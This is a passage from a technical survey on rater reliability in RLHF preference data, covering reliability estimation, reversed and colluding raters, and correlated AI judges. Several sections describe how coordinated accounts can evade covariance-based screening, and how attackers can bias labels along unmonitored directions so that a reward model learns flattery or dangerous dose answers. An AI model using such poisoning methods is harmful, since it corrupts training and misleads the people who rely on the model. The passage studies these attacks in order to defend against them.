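*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) introduced RGPO, which estimates reliability before training begins. It applies Dawid and Skene's full model, which gives each rater a table of nine probabilities for how often they report A, a tie or B when the truth is each of the three. The estimate uses only the votes, not the responses, so it needs several raters per comparison.

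Leaving ties aside, suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and choose B. If A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the reliable rater outweighs the other two.

RGPO drops comparisons it classifies as ties and weights the others more heavily when reliable raters agree more. The adjustment is mild in the main setting, where the weight ranges only from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

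On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the agreement weights, so most of the gain came from re-estimating the preferences. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, RGPO raised the Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered that of a Qwen2.5 7B model from 78.2% to 77.1%.

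Some of the improvement may come from discarding close comparisons. RGPO classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote. As a check, Huang and colleagues instead removed the comparisons on which raters reported the least confidence. This gave 36.1%, so removing uncertain comparisons doesn't seem to account for the whole gain.

The individual reliability scores are harder to interpret. A score is the average of the three probabilities of a correct report, so a rater who always identifies the better response but never declares a tie gets at most 0.67. The average score in MultiPref was 0.65. Huang and colleagues traced most scores below 0.4 to raters with very few labels, not to evidence of poor work.

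RGPO also improved results on HelpSteer2. The public data contain no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in a comparison's list of labels as a rater. The positions differed systematically in how they scored responses, but they don't identify individual people. A higher win rate here therefore can't show that the method found unreliable individuals, as was also true with RE-PO's single virtual rater.

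### Using reversed raters instead of discarding them

Signed multipliers have had their clearest successes in simulated control tasks. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present TriTrust, which learns a reward network and one signed "trust" value per rater at the same time. It builds on PEBBLE, a method that alternates between collecting comparisons and training a policy. If y is 1 when the rater picks A and 0 otherwise, each label moves the trust value β by a multiple of

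$$\big(y - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)\,\Delta.$$

A rater's β rises when their choices agree with the fitted margins and falls below zero when their choices oppose the margins, in which case their labels count in reverse. For a rater who chooses at random, the average update moves β towards zero.

The main experiments used four simulated raters, three honest and one reversed, each judging different pairs. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters suspicious labels without using rater identities, had about half of TriTrust's rate. In a running task, TriTrust's return was about 800 and RIME's 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth rater was random instead of reversed.

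A reversed rater can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with two honest raters, two random ones and one reversed, TriTrust scored 533 after 500 comparisons. It scored 263 when a random rater replaced the reversed one. The reversed rater was more useful in three of the four such pairs of crowds, but the difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* shows how many more comparisons are needed when some labels are reversed and nobody knows which raters reversed them. If the share of reversed labels is known, the number of comparisons grows by the same factor as for evenly spread label flips, which is 2.8 at 20%. If 20% of raters instead answer at random, the factor is only 1.6. If the share of reversed labels is unknown, the paper's upper bound squares the factor for reversed labels, giving 7.7 at 20%, apart from a logarithmic term. Identifying the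 reversed raters and inverting their labels would avoid this increase altogether.

Hosseini and colleagues also compared TriTrust with a correctness-probability model on the same reward network, using two honest raters, two random raters and one reversed rater. TriTrust reached a return of about 950, while the correctness model levelled off around 850 and later dropped to about 700. Both models can represent these three types of rater exactly, so the difference must come from training. TriTrust includes an extra weight that suppresses raters with low trust more quickly. Without that weight, it reached only about 550, so the experiment doesn't show that TriTrust's signed likelihood is better than the correctness model's likelihood.

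### The likelihood can't determine the sign

Negating every reward and every multiplier leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\sigma\big((-\beta_k)(-\Delta)\big) = \sigma(\beta_k\Delta).$$

In Crowd-BT, negating the rewards and replacing each rater's reliability η with 1 − η leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Three honest raters and one reversed rater therefore explain the data exactly as well as one honest rater and three reversed raters with the opposite reward. More data doesn't help tell these apart, and a policy trained on the wrong reward would do the opposite of what the honest raters want.

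The likelihood alone does not determine the sign of the reward. TriTrust starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every rater, so its first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which follows the majority. Hosseini and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each crowd below and counted how often the fitted reward had the right sign.

| Crowd | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
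|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the reward starts out large and random, the first updates favour whichever raters happen to agree with it. In crowds of ten, starting the reward at zero gave the right sign about 99% of the time whenever honest raters outnumbered reversed ones. Random raters had little effect because they don't consistently push the reward in either direction.

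These simulations gave every rater the same number of labels. In real data, where some raters label more than others, an unweighted first step follows the majority of labels rather than the majority of raters, so a few very fast reversed raters could determine the sign.

For Crowd-BT, Chen and colleagues recommend starting every rater at η = 1 if the crowd is better than random on average. Otherwise, they suggest measuring each rater on a few comparisons with known answers. Very few trusted comparisons are needed to determine only the sign. The majority of 11 trusted labels gives the correct sign 99.9% of the time at a margin of 2 and 95% of the time at a margin of 1.

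Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting each rater's loss by whether their answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded, or when the responses are reordered. These weights don't depend on the fitted reward, but they can't distinguish reversed raters from accurate ones either, since reversed raters can be perfectly consistent.

### When bad raters work together

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* studies colluding voters who attack Rank Centrality, a standard method that scores items by a random walk. The walk moves more often towards items that win comparisons, and an item's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. If a fixed fraction of voters always choose the worse item, in some cases the relative error in the scores never falls below a constant, however many votes the organiser collects.

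The defence looks for voters with unusual combinations of votes. For each item, it asks a group of voters to compare that item with the same d opponents, and then does the following:

1. It assigns a plus or minus sign to each opponent and adds up each voter's votes with those signs.
2. It finds the median total and marks every voter whose total is far from it.
3. If it has marked more voters than chance would explain, it removes them.
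4. It repeats this for all 2^d patterns of signs.

With ten opponents there are 1,024 patterns. One of them exposes voters who prefer the item to five particular opponents but not to the other five, even if their overall count looks normal. A faster version splits the opponents into small groups. The method works for any share of bad voters below one half, and the paper proves that no algorithm can succeed in general at or above that share.

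In simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per pair, Rank Centrality's ranking became essentially random when 30% of voters always chose the worse item. The filter did better against every attack tested, and it roughly halved the error under the attack that damaged it most, in which the bad voters all followed one arbitrary order. However, the thresholds in the proof would remove nobody unless there were more than 10²¹ items, so the experiments used lower thresholds chosen by hand.

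Colluders who share an arbitrary order are also dangerous for methods that fit reliability and reward together, because consistent labels raise the likelihood more than noisy ones. Suppose honest raters judge comparisons with a margin of 1, while colluders always follow an order unrelated to the honest preference. Fitting the honest reward raises the log-likelihood by 0.11 per honest label, compared with treating every label as a coin toss. Fitting the colluders' order raises it by 0.69 per colluding label, because they never contradict that order. Once colluders supply more than about 14% of the labels, the model that fits best follows their order and classifies the honest raters as random. If the honest margin is 2.1, the threshold is 33%. Above the threshold, a method that starts from majority labels may still reach the honest solution, but the colluders' solution has a higher likelihood.

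### Trusted judgements when most raters are bad

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that an organiser who judges some items personally can find a nearly optimal set of items even when most raters are unreliable. Their raters score single items instead of comparing pairs. A fraction α of raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and may know how the reliable ones behave. The organiser aims to select a fraction b of the items whose average quality is at most e below that of the true best set of that size.

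The organiser's own judgements are essential when α is below one half, because the bad raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores exactly but assign it to the wrong items. No one could then tell from the ratings alone which group is reliable.

The algorithm first looks for groups of raters who favour the same items. Two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so it fills in the missing ratings by assuming that the complete table has a simple structure, as it would if many raters shared the same favourites. The reliable raters make up a fraction α of the total, so at most 1/α groups can be as large as theirs. The algorithm then uses the organiser's judgements to choose which group to believe.

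The number of items the organiser has to judge is of order

$$\frac{1}{b\,e^2},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, and doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. To find the better half of the items with a tolerance of 0.2, this is 50, or about 160 with the logarithm. But each rater must provide on the order of 1/(bα³e⁴) ratings. If 40% of raters are reliable, that is nearly 20,000 each, before constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say this number probably isn't optimal. At present, the result shows that a bad majority isn't always fatal, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure for preference data.

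### One number or a whole vector?

In Crowd-BT's model, a rater's mean signed vector is exactly (2η − 1)μ, where μ is the honest mean. Every rater's mean therefore lies on the line through zero and μ, at a position set by η. Shejole and colleagues' model is similarly restricted, because its table of every rater's valuation of every item has rank one, meaning that each rater's row is a multiple of the same list of rewards. An elliptical estimator on rater vectors also measures deviations from that line.

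The table applies both approaches to the earlier example with ten features and 50 labels per rater. The η column gives the reliability that matches the rater's position along μ. The last column shows how much the rater's deviation adds, on average, to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which averages 10 for an honest rater.

| Rater | η | Added squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 9.5 |
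| Reversed | 0 | 38 |
| Follows the shared preference but likes flattery just as much | 0.94 | 6.4 |
| Honest except for reversing every dose comparison | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| Always picks the better response | 1 (the maximum) | 9.4 |

The rater who likes flattery looks almost perfectly reliable from η alone, while the elliptical distance gives some evidence of a deviation. In the dose example, a single reliability number can do harm because a rater's good record on other subjects makes their wrong labels on doses seem more likely to be correct. RE-PO gives a label with q = 0.1 a 50% chance of being correct if the rater's η is 0.9, but a 78% chance if it is 0.97.

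The last row of the table shows a weakness of elliptical estimators. A rater who always picks the better response is more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and lies about as far beyond the honest centre as a random rater lies short of it. The two therefore have almost the same elliptical distance, although the first is the best rater in the crowd. A signed multiplier β separates them easily because it is large and positive for the consistent rater and zero for the random one.

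The extra dimensions also add noise, which makes random raters harder to detect, and more raters are needed to estimate the covariance matrix. That matrix has 55 separate entries with ten features and 5,050 with 100, while MultiPref has 227 raters. Methods with one number per rater also account for the difficulty of each comparison through q, so they don't penalise a rater who got mostly close calls. Rater vectors are comparable only if everyone's comparisons come from the same pool.

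No published experiment seems to compare an elliptical estimator on rater vectors with Crowd-BT, RE-PO or TriTrust on the same preference data. The most similar method that researchers have tested is the filter in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, which also examines many combinations of a voter's choices. The paper compares this filter with unfiltered Rank Centrality, but not with a method that estimates each voter's reliability.

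## What happens when raters' errors are not independent?

Under the strong contamination model, bad raters can depend on each other in any way, as long as their share stays below ε. But the guarantees in the last two sections assume independence elsewhere, mostly among the honest raters.

| Independence | Results that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Between one rater's labels | The separation formula, the ε/√m rates for batches |
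| Between honest raters | The batch theorems, Dawid and Skene's procedure, Crowd-BT, RE-PO |
| Between errors and content | rDPO, any method with one correctness probability per rater |

In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) point out that Dawid and Skene's procedure requires raters' errors to be independent of one another and each rater to be equally likely to err on every item.

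### Labels from the same rater

Suppose the random parts of any two of a rater's m signed vectors have correlation ρ in some direction. The variance of the rater vector in that direction then grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect, and the labels carry as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 labels and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9 and the labels are worth about 8.5. The correlation may come from a habit, such as a liking for bullet points, from tiredness, or from shared prompts. A rater who ranks four responses to one prompt, for instance, produces six comparisons that can't contradict each other.

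Correlated errors spread honest raters out more widely than the covariance of single comparisons suggests. The table uses the earlier example, with ten features and a cut-off that should flag 1% of honest raters.

| Labels per rater | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Honest raters flagged, correlation in one direction | Honest raters flagged, correlation in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2% | 27% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 14% | 95% |
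| 200 | 9.6 | 42% | nearly 100% |

Estimating the spread from the rater vectors themselves, as the MCD does, brings the false-alarm rate back to about 1%. But if the correlation affects all ten directions, the test then catches only about 16% of reversed raters at 50 labels per rater, instead of 98.5%. Unequal workloads complicate this correction, because the design effect grows with the number of labels per rater, m, and the busiest honest raters end up farthest from the center.

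At ρ = 0.1, no number of labels from one rater is worth more than ten independent ones, so the case for using fewer raters with more labels each weakens quickly. A constant ρ describes a stable habit, which has the same effect as honest variation in taste. Correlation does less harm when it fades with the distance between labels. If neighbouring labels have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with every further step, 50 labels are worth about 17 independent ones, and 500 are worth about 167.

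There is good evidence that raters drift, although most of it comes from other labelling tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks workers in CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 people each labelled 200 images in sequence. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. A single reliability score for this worker would give the early labels too little weight and the later ones too much. Two others drifted gradually and still passed the attention checks. These three workers were picked as clear examples, so they don't show how common drift is.

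Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students as they labelled seven batches of tweets in Setswana. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and runs of identical labels grew longer, especially for two of the students. Speed was less informative, because it didn't track the students' agreement. Run length is also easy to check in preference data. If the interface shuffles the positions, a rater's runs of "left" or "right" should average two labels, and much longer runs suggest that the rater has stopped reading.

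Hidden repeats test for drift more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying. Of 80 repeated items, one annotator kept the same label on 61 and the other on 67, and the few changes into and out of "annoying" were roughly balanced. Still, one annotator used "annoying" more often in a second batch, labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, so the change affected all groups of papers alike and did little harm to comparisons between them. Shuffling prompts protects preference data in the same way, by spreading the effects of a rater's fatigue across subjects.

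Asking a rater the same question again can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and therefore answers consistently.

### A shift across the whole crowd

Averaging over raters removes drift only if they drift in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that they may not. Their hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and suicide, come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and without conditions. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state changes the preference probability on prompt x by δ(x), the average preference becomes

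$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\,\delta(x).$$

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53:47, and the fitted margin moves from 0 to 0.12. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. At the ideal optimum, the odds between the two responses change by a factor of exp(0.12/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This factor is 3.3 at β = 0.1.

The shift exists even if raters are independent, but correlation between raters makes it harder to measure, because the design effect applies to groups of raters as well as to one rater's labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

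Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and have not tested the hypothesis. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of a Tülu 3 model on 200 prompts to see whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. They say the pilot can't establish a cause. Even a clear result would reveal little about strained human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the model's newly generated comparisons. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, would require companies' internal records.

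A developer could run a cleaner test by giving distressing prompts to a random half of the raters and then having all the raters judge the same comparisons. An elliptical estimator would not help with a shift that affects every rater, because the shift moves the centre and no rater looks unusual.

### When most raters share an error

An error shared by most raters is worse than one shared by all, because a robust method discounts the raters who avoid it. In the example with ten features and 50 labels, suppose 90% of raters like flattery as much as they like what the others prefer, perhaps because the guidelines praise a "warm tone". The robust centre moves to the 90%, which adds about 7 to the squared distance of the raters who are indifferent to flattery and gives them a reliability of 0.78. Discounting them raises the reward for flattery above what plain averaging would give.

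AI assistants could produce errors of this kind on a large scale. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a pre-registered experiment with 410 people who tagged themes in quotes from community conversations. When annotators could not see GPT-4's suggested tags, a majority of five chose 40% of them. The figure rose to between 81% and 87% when the suggestions were visible. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance.

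Some of the added tags may have been correct ones that people had missed. But agreement rose whether or not GPT-4 was right, and the failure rate on comprehension questions didn't change significantly, so neither agreement nor an attention check would have revealed the influence.

Developers rarely know how many raters consult a chatbot privately. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiences of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had seen workers use language models, and 14 of those 44 had noticed unusually similar answers from different workers. The most common clues were AI-like writing and very fast completion. Preference labels contain no writing, so of these two clues, developers would have only completion time.

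Even high agreement in ordinary human data can be hard to interpret. The three Setswana students had a kappa of 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend attending to scheduling, and deadlines late in the term may well explain much of the pattern. But we would also expect agreement that close if the students sat together and talked, even though the software hid their labels from each other.

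### How dependent are AI judges?

When models act as raters, researchers can give them all the same items and measure how dependent their errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, shown in the first row below. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels, including one made up of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the other rows come from their paper. All figures are for comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark with known answers. The last column applies the design-effect formula to judges instead of labels.

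| Panel | Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier models from different companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors correlated about as strongly between frontier models from different companies as between those from the same company.

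Kohli found that judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. If the judges had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's procedure did slightly worse than a simple majority on this test (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another dataset. The estimate for human panels was four to six effective votes, but it was based on labels drawn at random from a pool of 100 people's answers, so it leaves out errors that particular people share.

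A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The mixed panel in the last row was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. Measured correlation can also fall as decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on comparisons where position-biased judges already supported the rejected response. With 20% of the answers reversed, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel therefore appeared more independent, although only 79% of its most agreed-upon verdicts were correct.

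Adding more judges may not help when their errors are correlated. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a method that assumes independence can keep a constant error rate with infinitely many judges, even if each is better than random. In their example, the judges sometimes favor the wrong answer together, and the method treats their near-unanimous vote as overwhelming evidence.

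The best possible rule avoids the error in that example because judges agree more strongly when one particular label is true, so strong agreement in either direction is evidence for that label. This wouldn't work for preference data with shuffled positions and no position bias, because "A is better" and "B is better" are then interchangeable, so judges agree equally strongly whichever is true.

### Looking for dependence without the right answers

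Jaffe and colleagues provide a check that needs only the raters' votes. Code each vote as +1 or −1, and let r₁₂ be the covariance between the votes of raters 1 and 2. If raters are independent given the right answer, each covariance is a product of one number per rater, which implies

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} - r_{14}\,r_{32} = 0.$$

Suppose four raters are each right 80% of the time, and A and B are each better half the time. Every covariance is then 0.36 and the difference is zero. If raters 3 and 4 consult the same assistant and their covariance rises to 0.9, the difference becomes 0.19. For each pair of raters, the method adds up the absolute values of these differences over all choices of two other raters, then groups the pairs with high totals.

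Comparisons of unequal difficulty can also upset this pattern. With a fitted reward, one can instead code each vote as 1 for A and 0 for B, then subtract q, the predicted probability that A wins. If the reward is accurate, the residuals of independent raters won't correlate. Both checks need raters who judged the same comparisons, so neither works on datasets with one rater per prompt, such as HH.

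Both checks also miss an error that all raters share. If all raters copy one assistant with occasional slips, their votes look exactly like those of independent raters when the assistant is right. In the residual check, the fitted reward learns the assistant's preferences, so subtracting q removes them from the residuals. Only comparisons with trusted answers can reveal the error. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 of them to estimate how accurate their judges were and which mistakes they shared.

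### One person with many accounts

A contamination rate computed over raters is actually a fraction of accounts, so one person can raise it by opening more accounts. MultiPref had 227 raters. If all of them were honest, one person who added 26 accounts would control over 10% of the new total, and one who added 228 would control a majority. Once dishonest accounts are a majority, the fitted reward can take the opposite sign. Colluding voters defeat ranking methods for the same reason.

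A much smaller group of raters can bias an elliptical estimator if their vectors lie close together. The vectors are identical if a program submits the same labels on the same comparisons through every account. Suppose a program does this through 10% of accounts in the example with ten features and 50 labels, and their shared vector lies at the average reversed rater's position, 6.2 units from the honest centre.

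The MCD, set to keep half the accounts, selects the half with the smallest covariance determinant. On a scale where the full honest covariance has determinant 1, a half made up of the most central honest accounts has a determinant of about 0.022. Replacing some of them with the whole cluster lowers it to about 0.012, because identical points add spread only in the direction of the cluster. The MCD therefore keeps the cluster and stretches the ellipse towards it. The coordinated accounts then have a squared distance of about 2.4, compared with an average of 12 for honest ones, so they appear to be the most typical raters. If the same number of reversed raters worked independently, the test would flag nearly all of them.

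The remedy is to look for accounts that are too similar. In this example, the squared distance between two honest rater vectors averages 20. Among 250 honest accounts, a pair with a squared distance below 1 would appear by chance in only about one dataset in five. The person could vary the labels to avoid this check, but once the cluster's variance exceeds roughly a sixth of the honest variance, the MCD leaves the cluster out. Assigning comparisons at random also makes coordination harder, because copying labels between accounts no longer produces identical vectors.

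### Reliable on average, wrong on one subject

If the flip rate depends on the content, the earlier formula for evenly spread label flips still holds for each comparison, with its own rate ε(x). The labels therefore preserve the order of the responses only where ε(x) is below one half, whatever the average flip rate. Suppose comparisons about medicine doses make up 3% of the data, and raters flip 70% of those labels because the dangerous answer sounds more confident, but only 2% of the rest. Each rater then flips only about 4% of labels overall. On doses, however, an honest preference of 90% for the safe answer becomes a reported 34%, so the reward model learns to prefer the dangerous one, as it did with the targeted flips.

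One could estimate a separate reliability for each rater and subject, but a rater with MultiPref's average of 184 labels would have judged only five or six dose comparisons. Pooling the raters makes the error much easier to find. Twenty dose comparisons with trusted answers, each judged by a different rater, are enough to distinguish a crowd that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time. This works only if the developer already suspects the subject and has experts who can supply the answers.

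Random assignment of prompts matters here too. If a few specialists do all the dose comparisons, their rater vectors differ from everyone else's because their prompts differ, and an elliptical estimator may discard their labels even if they are correct. If the labels are wrong, nobody can tell whether the raters or the subject caused the errors. When many raters each judge some dose comparisons, we can check whether the errors come from one rater across many subjects or from many raters on this one.

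## What happens when there are more features than raters?

The examples with rater vectors had ten features, but real reward models have thousands. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) builds reward models on 2,048-dimensional embeddings from Gemma 2B, a small language model, and the last layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 features. An elliptical estimator that screens raters gets only one point per rater, so it needs many more raters than features.

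| Dataset | Raters | Raters per feature, 2,048 features | Raters per feature, 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 115 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 90,051 | 44 | 22 |

With 4,096 features, only Chatbot Arena has enough raters to meet the five points per dimension that Hubert and colleagues recommend for the MCD. However, its visitors cast an average of only 2.7 votes each, so their rater vectors are mostly noise.

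### When every rater is equally far away

Any three points in a plane that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and stretching the plane can make that triangle equilateral, so that its corners are interchangeable. The same is true of up to p + 1 points in p dimensions. An affine equivariant estimator gives the same distances before and after stretching, so it must place all these points at the same distance from the centre. For MultiPref's 227 raters, the sample mean and covariance would give every rater a squared distance of 225, whether the rater was honest or reversed.

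Having more raters than features avoids this problem, but the bounds for robust estimators are still discouraging. With 4,096 features, an M-estimator can break down at a contamination rate of 1/4,097, so two bad raters among 6,400 can be enough. Novikov's polynomial-time algorithm needs about p²/ε² raters for p features and a contamination rate of ε. With 1,000 features and 10% bad raters, that is 100 million raters, and a logarithmic factor in the theorem multiplies this by about 16,000. The depth estimator described earlier would need only about 100,000 raters, but nobody could compute it in 1,000 dimensions.

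### Detection with a known covariance

If a rater's labels are independent, the rater vector has the same covariance as a single signed vector, so a developer can estimate that covariance from all the comparisons instead of from the rater vectors. MultiPref has about 10,400 comparisons, which is only 2.5 per feature with 4,096 features. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.14 to 2.6.

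A problem would remain even if the covariance were known exactly. The table extends the earlier detection example to more features, with equally clear comparisons and the same 1% false-alarm rate.

| Features | Reversed raters flagged at 50 labels | Labels needed to flag 90% of reversed raters | Labels needed to flag 90% of random raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 35 | 150 |
| 100 | 53% | 80 | 340 |
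| 1,000 | 7% | 230 | 920 |
| 4,096 | 3% | 440 | 1,800 |

Reversing 50 labels adds 38 to the average squared distance, however many features there are. Among honest raters, the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2p) for p features, which is 4.5 with ten features and 91 with 4,096. Since the increase is proportional to the number of reversed labels, the number needed to distinguish a rater who reverses labels from honest raters grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

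Clearer comparisons greatly reduce the number of labels needed. With 4,096 features and honest raters who agreed with each other 81% of the time, about 80 labels per rater would be enough to flag 90% of reversed raters, and the average MultiPref rater gave 184.

But the table also assumes Gaussian features, whose difference vectors all have nearly the same length in high dimensions. Real pairs of responses can be very similar or very different. Suppose the standard deviation of the squared length of the feature difference across comparisons is half its average. With 4,096 features and 50 labels, this alone makes raters' squared distances vary by about 290, so the test would mostly flag raters who happened to get dissimilar responses. Subtracting the average squared length of each rater's own comparisons removes most of this effect.

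A group of bad raters can be detectable even if none of them is individually, because together they add variance in one direction. If 10% of raters reverse 50 labels each, they add about 3.4 to an honest variance of 1. By a standard result in random matrix theory, extra variance in one unknown direction becomes visible in the sample covariance only above about √(p/n), where p is the number of features and n is the number of raters. With 4,096 features, this threshold is 4.2 for 227 raters, as in MultiPref, and 1.1 for 3,196, as in Community Alignment. The group would therefore be visible only with a rater pool the size of Community Alignment's.

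### Regularised estimators

Regularised estimators add information about the shape of the ellipsoid that doesn't come from the data. Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2018), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, extend the MCD in this way. Their estimator, the MRCD, first rescales every feature by a robust measure of its spread. It then searches for the subset H of h points that minimises the determinant of

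$$K(H) = \rho\,T + (1-\rho)\,c\,S(H),$$

where S(H) is the subset's covariance, c corrects for keeping only central points, and T is a target matrix, usually the identity. The program picks the smallest ρ that keeps the largest variance within 50 times the smallest. Directions in which the subset has no variation then get a variance of ρ instead of zero, so every distance is defined.

The method works when the outliers are extreme. In one test, Boudt and colleagues used 39 gasoline samples, each measured at 226 wavelengths. Six samples contained added ethanol, and the MRCD identified all six. In simulations with 200 points, its error barely changed when 40% of the points were outliers, provided it kept only half the data. The number of dimensions mattered much more. With clean data, the error rose from 68 to 695 as the dimensions increased from 100 to 400. (The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence,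 adds up over dimensions, so a fourfold rise would have meant constant accuracy per dimension.)

The simulated outliers lay 50 or 100 units from the centre, in the direction where the honest data varied least, whereas a reversed rater with 50 labels is only about six units away. Regularisation can't restore the power lost to the extra dimensions. If the features are already whitened, the identity target is the true covariance, but the known-covariance test still flags only 3% of reversed raters at 4,096 features.

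Tyler and Yi's penalised M-estimators have a similar drawback. Their theorem covers weights for which ψ, a point's contribution to the scatter estimate, stays below some κ less than 1. Whatever the data, the estimated variances then lie between η and η/(1 − κ), where η is the size of the penalty. At κ = 0.9, the largest can't exceed ten times the smallest, so the estimate will be wrong even on clean data if the variances among honest raters differ by more than that. Tyler and Yi also propose a hybrid that subtracts the penalty matrix afterwards. It still can't break down when the centre is known, but they say how its tuning affects robustness needs more study.

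### Keeping a few directions

Another option is to project the rater vectors onto a few directions and measure distances there. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes comparisons in two compact ways that could be used for this. One uses 84 annotated features, such as length, politeness and sycophancy. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses the difference between two responses' embeddings into 32 numbers, about four of which are active for a typical pair. *LoRe* (2025), a method for personalising rewards, learns a low-dimensional projection of the embeddings and a short weight vector for each user.

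With 32 features and 50 labels, the elliptical test would flag 87% of reversed raters if the projection kept all the information about the shared preference, but 39% if it kept only half of δ², the squared length of the honest mean. Some loss is likely. In Verhoeven and colleagues' regressions, the annotated features and the datasets' metadata together explained 38% to 63% of the variation in the probability that a reward model gave to the recorded choice.

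The choice of directions determines which attacks the test can detect. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that matter most to raters. The feature "states a dangerous dose", with a variance of 0.03, would be among the first it drops. Before the projection, a rater who reverses every dose comparison stands out after about 350 labels. If the projection drops the dose feature and the remaining ones carry no information about it, the test can't detect this rater, however many labels it has.

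An attacker who knows which directions the projection keeps can bias labels along the ones it drops. In the earlier example, a rater follows the shared preference but likes flattery just as much. With 50 labels, this taste adds 6.4 to the squared distance, but only about 0.1 if the projection drops flattery. The reward model still trains on the full text, so it can learn to reward flattery from labels that pass the test. Training it on the projected features as well would block the attack, but the model would also lose everything else the projection drops.

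Keeping the directions secret helps little. Ten random directions out of 4,096 would preserve, on average, only 0.24% of the distance that reversal adds, so the test would flag reversed raters barely more often than honest ones.

### A single agreement score

The most drastic projection keeps only the direction of the shared preference and scores each rater by agreement with it. If we know that direction, the number of other features doesn't matter. In practice, we have to estimate the direction, and the estimate gets noisier as we add features.

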